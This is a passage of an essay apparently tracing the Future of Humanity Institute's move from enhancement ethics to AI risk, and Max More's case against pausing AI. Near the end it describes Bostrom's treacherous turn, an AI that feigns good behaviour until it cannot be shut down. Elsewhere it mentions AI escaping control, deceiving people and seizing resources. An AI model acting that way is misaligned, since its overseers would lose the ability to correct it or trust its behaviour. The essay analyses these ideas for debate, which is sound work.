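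Suppose that one policy carries a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a flourishing posthuman world, while another guarantees that humanity survives in comfort but never becomes posthuman. Applied strictly, Maxipok favours the first policy, because it has a 10% chance of an okay outcome and the second has none. Most people would regard that as monstrous. Bostrom could reply that Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, that nobody will face such a clear-cut choice, that he thought bangs much more likely than crunches, and that the rule therefore nearly always favours caution in practice.

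The reply is reasonable up to a point. A long pause is compatible with the definition because only a permanent loss of potential counts, and people who stopped for a century and then went on could still reach an okay outcome. But Bostrom hesitated even over this. He wrote that if a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, then a smooth transition that took eighty years would also be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He called this a "profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is ultimately valuable, and left it unresolved.

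## How the institute moved from human enhancement to catastrophe and AI

In 2003 Bostrom called global security the one nonnegotiable condition of the transhumanist project, but the institute he opened two years later spent much of its early years on human enhancement. The fullest account of how its work changed is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Anders Sandberg (2024), who was there almost from the beginning until it closed. He describes it as a kind of oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Other records confirm many of its dates for conferences, hires and grants, but there is often little evidence besides his word for why the institute's leaders made their choices.

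The Future of Humanity Institute planned to study catastrophe from the start. Its first web page listed four research programmes, with global catastrophic risks first. The next two were about enhancement, covering how to raise human potential and how people judge attempts to do so. AI had no programme of its own but was part of the fourth, on future technologies, along with molecular manufacturing. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, Bostrom named three streams of work in a speech at the founding: enhancement, catastrophic risks and better methods for studying very large questions. The staff later changed how much time they gave to each.

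### Enhancement research and the reversal test

The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, names Bristol as the coordinator and lists four areas of study: cognition, mood, physical performance in sport and the extension of life. The researchers were to document what science could do in each area, assess the ethics, help policymakers and inform the public. The Oxford group, which the institute shared with the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, studied cognition. The entry calls these technologies "dual-use", meaning that people could use them for enhancement as well as treatment. The institute's staff later used the term for biological research that could help people or kill them.

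Sandberg says openly that the grant was partly a way to support other research. The staff wrote the reports the EU was paying for and spent the rest of their time on the questions that most interested them. There were only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal work.

Much of the enhancement research was nevertheless close to what Bostrom and Sandberg had cared about since the 1990s. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to study the ethics of enhancement. A survey of cognitive enhancement that Bostrom and Sandberg published in 2009 was the institute's most cited article by 2011, according to the *Timeline*. Bostrom also discussed enhancement publicly as the institute's director. Smith (2006), in *The modern make-over*, interviewed him for Nature News in connection with TransVision, a Helsinki conference on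 human enhancement. He suggested being wary of drugs that permanently reduce the need for sleep, since humans might already have evolved to sleep less if that were so beneficial.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), the paper that served transhumanist aims most directly, was about the burden of proof. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, later co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He and Bostrom imagined a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence and asked whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance. They set aside objections of principle, such as a duty not to alter people's genes, and conceded that nobody can calculate those consequences. People therefore have to rely partly on intuition, which Bostrom and Ord suspected is distorted by status quo bias, an irrational preference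 for an option because it keeps things as they are.

One of Bostrom and Ord's examples came from a survey of electricity customers in California. Researchers asked two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord admitted that any single result might have another explanation, but thought the body of research pointed to a widespread bias.

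Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask anyone who thinks that raising human intelligence would make the world worse whether lowering it would make the world better. Almost everyone says no. An objector who says no must then believe that human intelligence is already at or near a local optimum, a point from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. That would be a surprising coincidence, because intelligence could take a wide range of values and few of them can be optima. The objector may still be right, but needs to give a reason.

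Sometimes there is a good reason to keep the present level. Normal body temperature passes the test easily, because the body's chemistry is adapted to it. A critic could likewise argue that people have built their institutions around present levels of intelligence and that any change would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answered this kind of reply with a second version of the test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. If it would be wrong to damage people's brains at that point to keep intelligence where it was, then disruption was probably not the real objection.

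Bostrom and Ord concluded that the case for genetic cognitive enhancement was "much stronger than commonly realized". *Reversal test*, a reference page on the website LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to longer life, the other major transhumanist aim. Under this test, people who oppose longer lives should check whether they would welcome shorter ones.

The reversal test is weaker against the worry that later dominated the institute's work. Among the objections to enhancement, Bostrom and Ord mention that more intelligent people might be better at inventing destructive weapons. Someone with that fear could accept that slightly lower intelligence would be better, because a less clever species might take longer to invent an engineered plague and might be safer for it, even if it also lost a great deal. More generally, the test is in tension with Bostrom's argument about existential risk,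 because it puts the burden of proof on people who resist a change, while his argument puts it on anyone who would make an irreversible one.

### The 2008 conference and the end of the enhancement programme

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. On the conference website, the institute defined these as risks that seriously threaten human well-being on a global scale, such as volcanic eruptions, pandemics and worldwide tyranny. It also listed past catastrophes, including the Black Death and both world wars. Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk excluded the world wars, but global catastrophic risks also include disasters from which humanity can recover.

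Bostrom had tied existential risk to the hope of a posthuman future, but a volcanologist or an epidemiologist could work on global catastrophes without any opinion about posthumans. In 2008, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. Its subjects included asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. AI was one of several topics at the conference, where Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke. In Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008), Bostrom rejected "gloomy despondency" and said the task was to find the most cost-effective ways to make the world safer.

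Transhumanists did not see the conference as a departure. James Hughes, who had founded the think tank IEET with Bostrom, attended it. IEET's newsletter, *EMERGENCE* (2008), reported CNN's coverage of the conference under a heading about Bostrom and "H+", the usual abbreviation for transhumanism. The same issue introduced Ćirković as a new IEET fellow.

By 2010 the institute was winding down its work on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg gives two reasons. Existential risk and AI looked more urgent and important, since enhancement seemed likely to have only a minor effect over the coming years. The academic debate had also settled into several fairly fixed positions, and another paper was unlikely to change philosophers' minds.

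Both reasons are plausible, and neither implies that anyone at the institute had changed their mind about whether enhancement was good. Sandberg also presents the change as an example of the institute's usual practice of taking up a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible and then leaving it to others. That describes AI governance better than enhancement. Enhancement had plenty of other researchers, and the institute left the topic partly because it expected little from it.

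The end of the EU grant in 2008 may have been a third reason. Much of what the institute published on enhancement over the next few years came out of work already under way. Sandberg does not say whether the staff looked for a similar grant.

The institute never dropped human enhancement completely. Sandberg and colleagues at the Uehiro Centre went on to study drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love. In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. Bostrom also addressed the US National Academies as part of their work on human gene editing, according to the institute's review of 2016.

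### From a chapter on AI to Superintelligence

Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. Sandberg recalls that the problem of superintelligent systems, especially ones that could improve themselves, turned out to be much deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a book of its own, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out in 2014.

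The institute's research followed the subject of Bostrom's book. A study group on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) discussed drafts, and its members wrote their own papers. In 2010 the institute published a technical report by Stuart Armstrong on how to make an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world. In January 2011 it held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference focused on AI, where participants received an early manuscript of the book. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there. The institute hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical researchers on AI safety.

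Ough connects the shift to advances in machine learning in the early 2010s. These advances help explain why AI stayed at the centre, but they explain less well why the shift began. When Bostrom started the chapter, as Sandberg remembers it, most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as moving fast. Sandberg also says that the institute's members at first saw AI mainly as a way to amplify human abilities, the older transhumanist hope, but that the risks soon became prominent.

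Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" set out two claims that became basic to later work on AI safety. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, including a pointless or harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would still tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as continuing to run and acquiring resources. The machine in Bostrom's 2002 paper that turns the solar system into a calculating device illustrates both. Sandberg says that in these papers the institute formalised discussions that were already going on among people worried about AI.

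*Superintelligence* kept some of the older interests. Besides building AI, Bostrom considered copying human brains into computers and improving human biology as possible routes to superintelligence. He opened the book with an unfinished fable about sparrows who want an owl to look after them and help them build nests. They go looking for an owl's egg, ignoring a one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle, who thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl.

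The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who would later run OpenAI, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. But the book's success as a warning was ambiguous, because some of the people who praised it went on to build the technology. Ough raises the possibility that executives like Altman would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

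Some of the criticism came from within the institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people would often have little need for a single machine with goals of its own, because many specialised AI services could provide most of the same benefits with less danger. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another institute, told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over. Baum thought it would be harsh to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake, given how little AI existed at the time, and accepted that the technology might turn in Bostrom's direction again. Developers have since worked hard on AI agents that pursue goals over long tasks, so the criticism is now stronger against the idea of a single machine than against the idea of a machine with goals.

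Governance was the last large area the institute added. Its staff concluded that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use the solution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a race between AI projects in which taking precautions slows a team down. If the winner takes everything, each team has a reason to skip precautions, even though all would be safer if none did. Allan Dafoe came in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program. It grew into the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

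By 2016 human enhancement was no longer a core research area. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists four: technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and macrostrategy, which Bostrom defined as the study of how present actions may affect humanity in the long term. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that it is a mistake to sort existential risks into separate categories such as AI and biology, because the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. According to Ough, the institute's staff usually replied that looking for deeper causes is reasonable but unlikely to give a small group quick results. Cremer also thought that much of the institute's research was of low quality.

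### The stated goals and the money

In an appendix, Sandberg collects the goals the institute published on its website over the years. In October 2005 it planned to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition". Two years later its goals were about how technology might affect the human condition and how people could respond to radical change. By October 2008 the institute promised only excellent scholarship on "big picture questions for humanity". In 2011 it wanted to clarify the choices that would shape humanity's long-term future, and in 2017 to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future".

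The institute had therefore dropped the idea of changing human beings from these statements by 2007, while ENHANCE was still running, and its stated goal gradually shifted from understanding the future to securing a good one. None of the statements mentions extinction or AI, even those from years when the staff worked on little else. A transhumanist could have signed the last one as easily as the first. The wording is better evidence of how the institute wanted to present itself than of its actual work.

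The money is more informative, because it has dates. The sums below are Sandberg's.

| Years | Source of money | Work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | European Union, for ENHANCE (no sum given) | Ethics of cognitive enhancement |
| 2006–2012 | £1.3m from James Martin, through the Oxford school he founded | Enhancement, catastrophic risk, the AI chapter, the first AI conference and the first safety hires |
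| 2012–2014 | £1.2m more from Martin's school and £225,000 from a private donor | Completion of *Superintelligence* |
| 2013–2016 | £0.9m from Amlin, a reinsurance company | Errors shared by insurers' models of disasters |
| 2015 | $1.8m from the Future of Life Institute and €2m from the European Research Council | AI safety, and decisions under great uncertainty |
| 2017 | £1.6m from Open Philanthropy | Launch of the governance programme |
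| 2018 | £13.3m from Open Philanthropy | Expansion to about 40 staff |

The institute's turn to AI began before the 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy, which became its most important funder, so that funding cannot explain how the turn began. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, on principles inspired by effective altruism. When the grant arrived, Bostrom had been working on AI risk for eight years and his book had been out for almost three. The 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of technology, also came after the book.

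Martin's school is a better candidate. It agreed to a second round of funding in 2011, the year of the first AI conference and of Armstrong's appointment. But that money was for studying long-range technological change and its social impact, which would have covered enhancement too. It also paid for quite different research, in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. And Bostrom had started writing about AI two years before the school agreed to the funding.

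Private donors are harder to rule out. By Sandberg's figures, they supplied about a fifth of the institute's income between 2005 and 2016, and he doesn't say what they hoped to get for it. Some may have cared more about AI than about the institute's other work.

In the early years, funding seems to have drawn the institute away from catastrophe and AI. The EU paid for research on enhancement, and Amlin paid for work on insurance that Sandberg calls "not a natural fit". He quotes someone at the institute who blamed its scattered research on a shortage of unrestricted funds, which meant that "we have to chase academic funding pots". More generous donors then allowed the staff to drop such work.

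Funders had a large effect on the scale of the new programme, and probably on how long it lasted. The governance programme began within a year of Open Philanthropy's first big grant, and the institute, which once had three researchers, grew to around 40 people. Since its main donor now shared its concern with existential risk, the institute had no financial reason to return to work on enhancement. However, much of the £13.3m went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring and later froze it.

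### What remained of transhumanism

Some of the old interests survived under other names, most clearly uploading, which scholars called whole brain emulation. The institute held a workshop on it in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap the following year. Later papers dealt with feasibility, ethics and safety. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, the extropian economist who had become an associate of the institute, worked out what an economy of copied minds might look like. In 2023 the institute and the Foresight Institute held another workshop on emulation in Oxford, with many of the original participants.

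A 2012 report by Sandberg and Armstrong, "Indefinite Survival Through Backup Copies", is about both immortality and catastrophe. Anything with a fixed chance of perishing in each period will almost certainly perish eventually. It can escape this if it can make copies of itself that face independent dangers. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that the number of copies needs to grow only logarithmically with time, which is very slow.

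For example, suppose each copy has a 50% chance of perishing in every period, and the survivors can replace the lost ones. Let the number of copies in period *t* be 2 log₂ *t*, which gives two copies in period 2 and only 20 in period 1,024. The chance of losing all the copies in period *t* is then 1/*t*². These chances shrink so quickly that, counting from period 2, the chance of surviving for ever is one half. The result assumes that the copies face independent dangers, so it would fail if a disaster struck them all together. Sandberg discusses the result as a strategy for civilisations, though a transhumanist can also read the report as describing a way to live a very long time.

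In its last years the institute started a programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long. This continued the old belief that a mind could run on a computer, but the researchers now asked what people would owe such a mind. Bostrom and Shulman considered digital beings that might gain far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and asked how humans could share a world with them. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues used leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness to assess whether any existing AI systems might be conscious.

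Sandberg continued to defend transhumanism openly. On 16 February 2023 he and Elise Bohan, also of the institute, discussed transhumanism and the ethics of enhancement on a panel with the sociologist Steve Fuller. In his history he still writes of "wondrous and desirable posthumanities" that people could develop if they survive, though he adds that they could also lose much of what they value in the process.

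Bostrom returned to hopeful futures in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, published in 2024, just before the institute closed. He supposes that superintelligent AI has gone well and machines can do everything people now do, and asks what would then give human life meaning. Some readers thought he had become more optimistic, but he denied this in an interview for Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, saying there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking". He said he had written about the dangers first because they seemed more urgent. He gave this explanation in retrospect, but it fits the priorities he had argued for since 2003, which put security first in order to protect the possibility of posthuman life. Critics argue instead that the research on risk was transhumanism under a new name.

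### The closure

In its final statement, the Future of Humanity Institute attributed its closure to administrative pressure from the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg gives the same account with more feeling. His colleagues had a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small approved grant into an account they could spend from. Oxford said publicly only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close the institute. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

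Other former members partly blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his August 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated poorly and had neglected relations with the university. Sandberg concedes much of this, writing that the institute did not invest enough in university politics and sometimes misjudged how its messages would come across. The subject alone is unlikely to have been the problem, since the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in the same faculty, outlasted it.

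In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic, was likely to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. The email asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published it himself with an apology and called it disgusting. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The *Timeline* presents this controversy as what led to the closure, but the freeze had begun more than two years before the email came out. Bostrom also says the university told him that the email played no part, and Oxford has not disputed this. The scandal may still have cost the institute allies when it most needed them.

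Bostrom has not gone back to a university. He told Ough in 2024 that he was "a free man" and had had enough of academic life. He thought *Deep Utopia* might be his last book, because books take years and he expects artificial general intelligence so soon that shorter projects are a better use of his time. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm and has been working on *Grand Futures*, a very long book about the physical limits on what an advanced civilisation could achieve.

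## The extropian objection to precaution

In 2004, the year before the Future of Humanity Institute opened, the Extropy Institute held the Vital Progress Summit to answer people who wanted to restrict new technology. Natasha Vita-More chaired it, and the main speakers included Ray Kurzweil, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute. Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* grew out of their discussions. It sets out how he thinks people should make decisions about risky technology, and he still relies on it when he writes about AI.

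More was arguing with campaigners against pesticides, genetically modified crops and medical biotechnology, not with Bostrom. He and Bostrom disagreed about harms that nobody would survive to correct, but they agreed about much else. Bostrom also expected most bans to fail, and he and Toby Ord later designed the reversal test to expose the same status quo bias that More saw in environmental regulation.

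### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties include some form of the precautionary principle, which More traces to a German rule called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. He finds three elements in every version: an activity might harm people or the environment, scientists are unsure about cause and effect, and people may take protective measures anyway.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much they demand. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, from the late 1990s, covers any threat of harm, however minor, leaves out cost-effectiveness, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An extreme version, which More also quotes, would permit no new technology until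 scientists had proved it harmless.

More complains that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst case for a new technology but not for doing without it. In his view, they worry about synthetic chemicals while hunger and infection kill people now, and they assume that restrictions do no harm. He suggests that limiting pesticides would probably raise cancer rates, though he gives no figures. He also prefers the common law to a rule that stops an activity before anyone has shown harm in court. Under the common law, people pay for injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He thinks that if earlier generations had applied the principle widely, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

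These objections are strong against the extreme version, since nobody can prove that a technology will never do harm. They are much weaker against the Rio wording, which already requires governments to consider costs and applies only to serious or irreversible damage. Although More says every version is inadequate, most of his examples depend on the stricter ones.

### What More proposed instead

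More kept revising his alternative. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he announces nine components but lists ten. More (2005) then sent the extropians' mailing list an "almost-final" draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, which he described as a replacement for precaution and the centre of a book he was writing.

Extropians argue that because people benefit from being free to develop technology, anyone who wants to restrict it should bear the burden of proof. This reverses the Wingspread rule, but a critic with good enough evidence can still overcome the presumption in favor of freedom.

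Decision-makers should judge the evidence by the available science, not by public alarm. In the 2005 version, More asks them to choose disinterested experts, appoint someone to argue the other side, publish their forecasting methods, and hear from everyone the decision might affect. These requirements would restrain an enthusiastic company as much as a frightened public, and an environmental campaigner could accept most of them.

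More also wants decision-makers to count the harms of restricting a technology as fully as the harms of the technology itself. He wants them to compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and to estimate the benefits people would lose under a restriction and the risks of whatever people would use instead. He also wants them to treat natural and technological risks alike, because a poison is equally dangerous whether it comes from a plant or a factory.

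*The Proactionary Principle* says that any restriction should be proportionate, and that people should consider one only if a possible harm has both "significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, they should discount the harm according to how easily they could adapt to it. More generally, *The Proactionary Principle* favors compensation and repair over prohibition.

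Finally, decision-makers should set a trigger for revisiting the decision once conditions may have changed. A temporary ban that expires unless someone renews it would satisfy this requirement, as would a permit that officials must review after five years.

Some of these instructions conflict when the possible harm is extinction, and More doesn't say which should take precedence. He gives priority to threats against human and other intelligent life and to irreversible harms over temporary ones, which puts extinction at the top. But he also gives priority to proven dangers over hypothetical ones and to immediate threats over distant ones, which puts it near the bottom.

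### A vaccine under both principles

Suppose a new malaria vaccine would save 50,000 children a year, but after the trials there is still a 10% chance that it has a rare side effect that would kill 1,000 children a year. A further study, lasting four years, would determine whether it does.

Under the Wingspread rule, the regulator waits because the manufacturer has not proved the vaccine safe. Over four years, the delay prevents an expected 400 deaths from the side effect, but 200,000 children die whom the vaccine would have saved. Under More's principle, the regulator would have to count those children's deaths. A 10% chance of a much smaller harm would not justify a ban, but it might justify warning doctors and monitoring patients, with a date for reviewing the results. A regulator who followed the Rio wording could reach the same decision, because waiting four years is not a cost-effective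 way to prevent 400 deaths.

Those numbers are invented, but a similar complaint has been made about the malaria vaccine RTS,S. According to *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, the vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, and six of those years were due to World Health Organization "precautions" after other regulators had already approved it. Officials have an incentive to be too cautious, because parents know whom to blame if their child dies of a side effect, but a malaria death during the delay looks like any other malaria death.

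More's principle works well here because doctors can see harmful side effects and stop giving the vaccine. Suppose instead that the product, perhaps an engineered organism, has a small chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. A four-year delay would still lead to 200,000 deaths. If the study would reliably detect the danger, waiting saves more lives on average whenever the chance of extinction is above 1 in 40,000, even without counting future generations.

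More tells decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which here is to wait. But he also tells them to consider restrictions only when a harm has significant probability. He names no threshold, and 1 in 40,000 may not qualify. The condition sensibly stops people from blocking anything they like by imagining a terrible enough disaster and giving it a tiny probability. But it might also lead people to ignore a real danger because they think it unlikely. Bostrom would not accept that risk, since he thought even a 1% chance of existential disaster deserved very serious attention.

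### Applying the principle to AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Its signatories wanted developers to build such systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". Like the Wingspread Declaration, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. The magazine Reason objected that meeting this standard would require nearly perfect foresight.

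More replied in the essay "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress", which Cannon (2023) quotes and summarises in *AI Apocalypse*. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought tougher measures would be worse. He expected China and Russia to ignore a pause or exploit it, and worried that it would hold back medicine and life extension. A few months later, he argued in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" that people preoccupied with the dangers of advanced AI should also consider how much better it could make their lives.

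The contrast in that title is closer to Bostrom's view than it sounds, since he also counts permanently missing that opportunity as an existential disaster. A temporary pause is not such a disaster by itself, so More needs another reason to object to delay, which is that people would die in the meantime.

Max More's case against slowing AI makes three claims: that catastrophe scenarios are speculative, that restriction has unseen victims, and that trial and error is the safest way to learn. People can accept some of these and reject others. The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, for example, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the risk from AI is momentous, but agrees with More that a moratorium would not stop secretive developers.

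### How speculative is the danger?

More points out that people have predicted global disasters for centuries and have repeatedly been wrong. Cannon reports that More thinks humans like to fantasise about the apocalypse and that such fantasies sell books and films. The record of failed predictions is good evidence that people exaggerate dangers such as overpopulation, but poor evidence about extinction because, as Bostrom had argued, only survivors can look back at it.

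In the essay on existential opportunity, More also borrowed a method from the writer Rohit Krishnan, which multiplies the probabilities of all the conditions that must hold before AI causes a catastrophe. *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023) lists eight conditions: the AI must have real intelligence, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If each has a probability of 50%, the chance of catastrophe is only 0.4%.

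The result depends heavily on the input probabilities. If each is 90%, the result is 43%. The method also works only if every item is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier items. Uniqueness does not look necessary, since several AI systems could cause a disaster together. An AI that is intelligent and deceptive is more likely to escape control than a typical program, so treating the items as independent makes the result too low.

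David Wood, a futurist who shares most of More's hopes, objected that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways. People might misconfigure a system or hack it, it might encounter conditions its designers never expected, or it might interact badly with other AIs. He concluded that people should add the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of about 18.5%, slightly less than their 20% sum because more than one could happen. But Wood also thinks disaster would come from two or more things going wrong together. If so, neither adding nor multiplying is enough alone, and one has to multiply the probabilities within each route before adding the routes together.

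More replied in the comments on Wood's post that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying and had presented his own list of obstacles to disaster without doing so. He still thought this approach mostly suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he accepted Wood's approach for the whole range of AI risks. This concession matters because the very small number had been one reason to regard the danger as speculative.

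In late 2025 More attacked two comparisons used to argue for a pause: the early fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. Both cases, he wrote, as Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* reproduces his words, involved "small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks", while AI is "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain". He has a good point about the ban, since a ban on AI would be much harder to enforce. But if he is right about the difference, the bomb comparison becomes more worrying. Physicists could calculate that the atmosphere would not burn, and if nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, nobody can rule out disaster.

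### The people who would benefit from AI

More's claim about unseen victims has the most force in medicine. When he first circulated his principle, the life-extension website Fight Aging! welcomed it in *The Proactionary Principle*, arguing that giving up research would lead to "millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a January 2026 debate between More, Yudkowsky and other old extropians, in which More made the same point about artificial general intelligence, arguing that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help.

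The claim is true of any restriction that delays a useful technology, and people who want to slow AI should admit it. But it doesn't settle how much the victims of delay should count against the risk that everyone dies. Decision-makers overlook other people too. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) compares the two principles using fossil fuel production. Companies gain from acting early and don't suffer all the harm from contamination, while people who fear for their water would rather wait for more certainty. So how much knowledge people demand before acting tends to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company developing AI has a similar reason to find the evidence of danger insufficient.

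More's own forecasts reduce the number of deaths he can blame on a pause in AI development. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More doubts that the current kind of AI, built on large language models, will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. If he is right, few people would die of ageing because of a short pause, but there would also be less danger for the pause to prevent.

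### When the first error is final

According to More, being proactive means "learning by acting" as well as thinking ahead. People discover what a technology does by using it on a small scale and correcting what goes wrong. If they stop, they lose both the benefits and the experience that would have made the next step safer.

A pause on AI might make this worse by creating a "hardware overhang". Chips would keep improving while developers trained no larger models. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once and jump to far stronger systems without building the intermediate ones they might have learned from. This is More's best argument about AI safety because it gives even people who are very frightened of AI a reason to prefer steady progress. The argument depends on chip production continuing during the pause and governments lifting the limits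 all at once.

But trial and error fails if nobody survives the error, as transhumanists had conceded in their own FAQ in 1999. Yudkowsky applied the point to superhuman AI in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (*TIME*, 2023), writing that humanity would not "dust itself off and try again". The compensation, adaptation and later review in More's principle all take place after the harm, so they cannot help if the harm is extinction.

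More can reply that the first error need not be the final one. If AI improves gradually, developers will learn from the small failures of weak systems before strong systems can fail in large ways. This reply works only if there is no sudden leap, so his position depends heavily on his doubts about an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, an AI about as capable as a human researcher designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass people within months or even days.

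More first set out these doubts in 1998, in a discussion of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's prediction of a technological "singularity". He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he argued that thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking more deeply. Vinge himself had noted that a dog with a much faster brain still could not play chess. More argued that even a very fast human-level AI would have to wait for experimental results and cooperate with slower people. He also observed that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it.

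That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program could copy itself and edit its own code, which a scientist cannot do with a brain. *Singularity Analysis*, an early reply to More and other sceptics, bases its case on the design of a "seed AI" meant to enhance itself. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is outside the extropian circle, has since defended a doubt like More's, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the expected explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

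More returned to the subject in 2025 with a series of essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", from June, again questions whether human-level AI would lead immediately to superintelligence, and argues that economics and other non-technical factors will slow AI's practical effects. Companies took a long time to reorganise around electricity, for example, and laws and public mistrust can also hold a technology back. In "The Non-Singular Singularity", from August, More asks writers to be clearer about what they mean by "the" singularity, since they use the word for different things.

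The point about slow adoption is plausible, but it does little to answer Yudkowsky, because a dangerous system inside a laboratory does not need the rest of the economy to adopt it. More and Prisco both acknowledged that AI was assisting with mathematical proofs, and it has now settled famous open problems. Proofs need no customers, regulators or experiments, and some of the work of improving AI is similar, so the constraints More describes may be weakest where an intelligence explosion would begin.

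Gradual progress would not make trial and error safe in every case. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people could still shut it down, and acts on its real goals only once they can't. Developers who judged the AI by its early behaviour would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

More also argues that no single AI is likely to dominate. In Cannon's summary, he appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or tend 100 gardens in a day, while a person can write one report or tend one garden. The AI gives up ten reports for each garden it tends, so it gains by trading a person fewer than ten reports to tend one instead. But the principle assumes that each side keeps what it owns. An AI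 strong enough to take the person's land and electricity might gain more by doing so than by trading. More adds that many AIs with conflicting goals would probably compete with one another. That competition might prevent one AI from taking over, but it would not guarantee that any of them protected people.

### Wood's third path

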